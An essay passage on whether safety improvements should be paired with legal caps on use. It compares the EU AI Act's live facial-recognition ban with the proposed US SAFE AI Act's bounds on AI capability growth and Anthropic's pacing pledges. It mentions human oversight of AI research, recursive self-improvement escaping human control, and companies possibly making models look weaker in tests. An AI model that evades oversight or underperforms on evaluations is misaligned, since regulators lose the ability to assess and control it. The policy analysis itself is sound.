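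In facial recognition, a filter that rejects bad pictures makes existing searches safer without opening up a new use. A fast, accurate algorithm creates a new use by letting officers identify people in the street with a phone. In AI, the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable also opened up a new use, because the company treated them as a condition of general release.

The same reasoning favours safety work that users will be slow to respond to, and work whose benefits they underestimate. Safetywashing leads people to overestimate the benefits of safety work, so a company or regulator could accept a danger it would otherwise have refused. Measuring and publicising a system's remaining dangers avoids this problem.

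However, a researcher who works only on systems already in use, for fear of making unreleased models releasable, may start after the designers have made the important decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Adding safety later costs more and is sometimes impossible. A cap on use would let the researcher start earlier without that fear, which is a good reason to combine repair with a cap.

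### Europe's limit on live cameras

The European Union already caps police use of facial recognition in this way. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, however accurate the software is. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to myctrl.tools' *Real-time Remote Biometric ID Prohibited*.

The European Parliament voted for a full ban in June 2023 but accepted exceptions in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may use: searches for people such as missing children and kidnap victims, threats such as terrorism, and suspects in serious crimes. According to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, these crimes must be listed in an annex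 to the Act and carry at least four years' imprisonment. Even then, the text reproduced by Prighter allows use only when it is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes.

This is stricter than the British government's plan, under which officers would need to believe that wanted people might be in the area. It also differs from the American proposals to let police use any software that scores high enough in a test. Under those proposals, a better algorithm would allow more searches, whereas in Europe the short list of permitted purposes would stay the same even if a company halved its error rate. Accuracy might still matter a little, because it is hard to argue that software which rarely finds anyone is strictly necessary.

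The ban leaves out a good deal:

- It covers live scanning only. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), which has the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?", explains that the Act treats searches of recorded footage separately. A retrospective search like the one that led police to Dillon would fall outside the ban.
- It applies only to use, as the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, points out. The ban therefore doesn't stop a European company from building live recognition software or selling it.

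The Act restricts how police may use facial recognition, but it also lets developers keep correcting the software. Another part of Article 5 bans systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* includes an exemption for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. Developers can therefore still label their photographs to check whether they include enough dark-skinned women.

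### An American power to limit the pace of AI

In the United States, members of Congress Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. They released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the text, a discussion draft, on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs' office, the sponsors describe the act as a minimum to which states could add.

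Much of the bill concerns the safety of individual models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it matters more that the bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

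If companies may release any model that meets a safety standard, better safety methods let them release more powerful models, just as a higher test score would let police use more facial recognition. A limit on growth, however, doesn't loosen when models become safer. Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, so it would do less to prevent risk compensation than a limit on growth would, though it would still keep the worst models off the market.

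A bound on growth also differs from a fixed ceiling because capabilities keep rising, so it lowers the danger only if safety improves faster. As an invented example, suppose CAISI let capabilities grow by 10% a year while safety work grew by 20%. Capability per unit of safety work would fall by about 8% a year. If safety work grew by only 5%, that ratio would rise despite the limit.

CAISI would also need a way to measure growth. Counting the computing power used in training is fairly easy, but recent progress has come mostly from better methods, which that count would not include. The combined scores that Ren and colleagues used would reflect both computing power and methods, but a company near its limit would then have a reason to make its model look weaker in tests.

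The draft gives a regulator the power to set limits but sets none itself, so a future administration could leave that power unused. Hashim and colleagues call the timetable the draft's biggest problem. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

#### Two weeks or a full stop

Some companies say they want limits too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with people no longer in charge. Anthropic has started by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. In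 *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer to slow down extremely small. He had earlier compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought then that Amodei was offering to slow down to 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 is closer. He wrote that the car needs to stop.

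Häggström's argument supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days at most, and less in practice, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the research. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is enough time to do useful safety research or pass a law, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks AI development is heading for catastrophe.

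### Repair in exchange for a cap

Reformists and abolitionists could both gain by agreeing that a system should be repaired only if the law also limits its use. Reformists would get fewer errors, and abolitionists would get a limit that better software can't remove. Microsoft set a similar condition on its own in 2020, when it refused to sell facial recognition to police until Congress regulated the technology.

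A reformist would object mainly to the delay. People in jail because of a false match shouldn't have to wait for a legislature, and British police have used software with a known bias for more than two years. The condition makes more sense for new uses than for existing ones. A government could correct its existing database search at once, but hold back phone checks in the street until legislators had decided by law who may use them and when. An AI company could fix a model that is already public without waiting for CAISI, and the bound would apply to its next model.

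Reformists would also object to losing benefits. Police would leave some crimes unsolved, and slower AI progress could delay medical treatments. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they learn from would be less capable and there would be less to steal. That reply is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but would not be if they caught up.

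Abolitionists would object that a legal cap on police use is easier to undo than a repair to the software. A later parliament could add crimes to Europe's list of exceptions, and the police would then have accurate software and no embarrassing errors to hold them back. Even a force that may scan a crowd only for a kidnapped child has to own the cameras and the software. Someone who shares Hassein's view would want a full ban on police use first, and would then see little reason to fix software that police couldn't use.

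The equivalent demand in AI is to stop development before doing anything else. Unlike Hassein, many people who want that would welcome alignment research during the halt, because they hope to build the technology eventually if someone learns how to control it. The SAFE AI Act might therefore appeal to both sides for a while. The wording Hashim and colleagues quote doesn't specify how tight the bounds should be, so CAISI might use the same power for a slowdown like Amodei's or something much closer to the stop Häggström wants.
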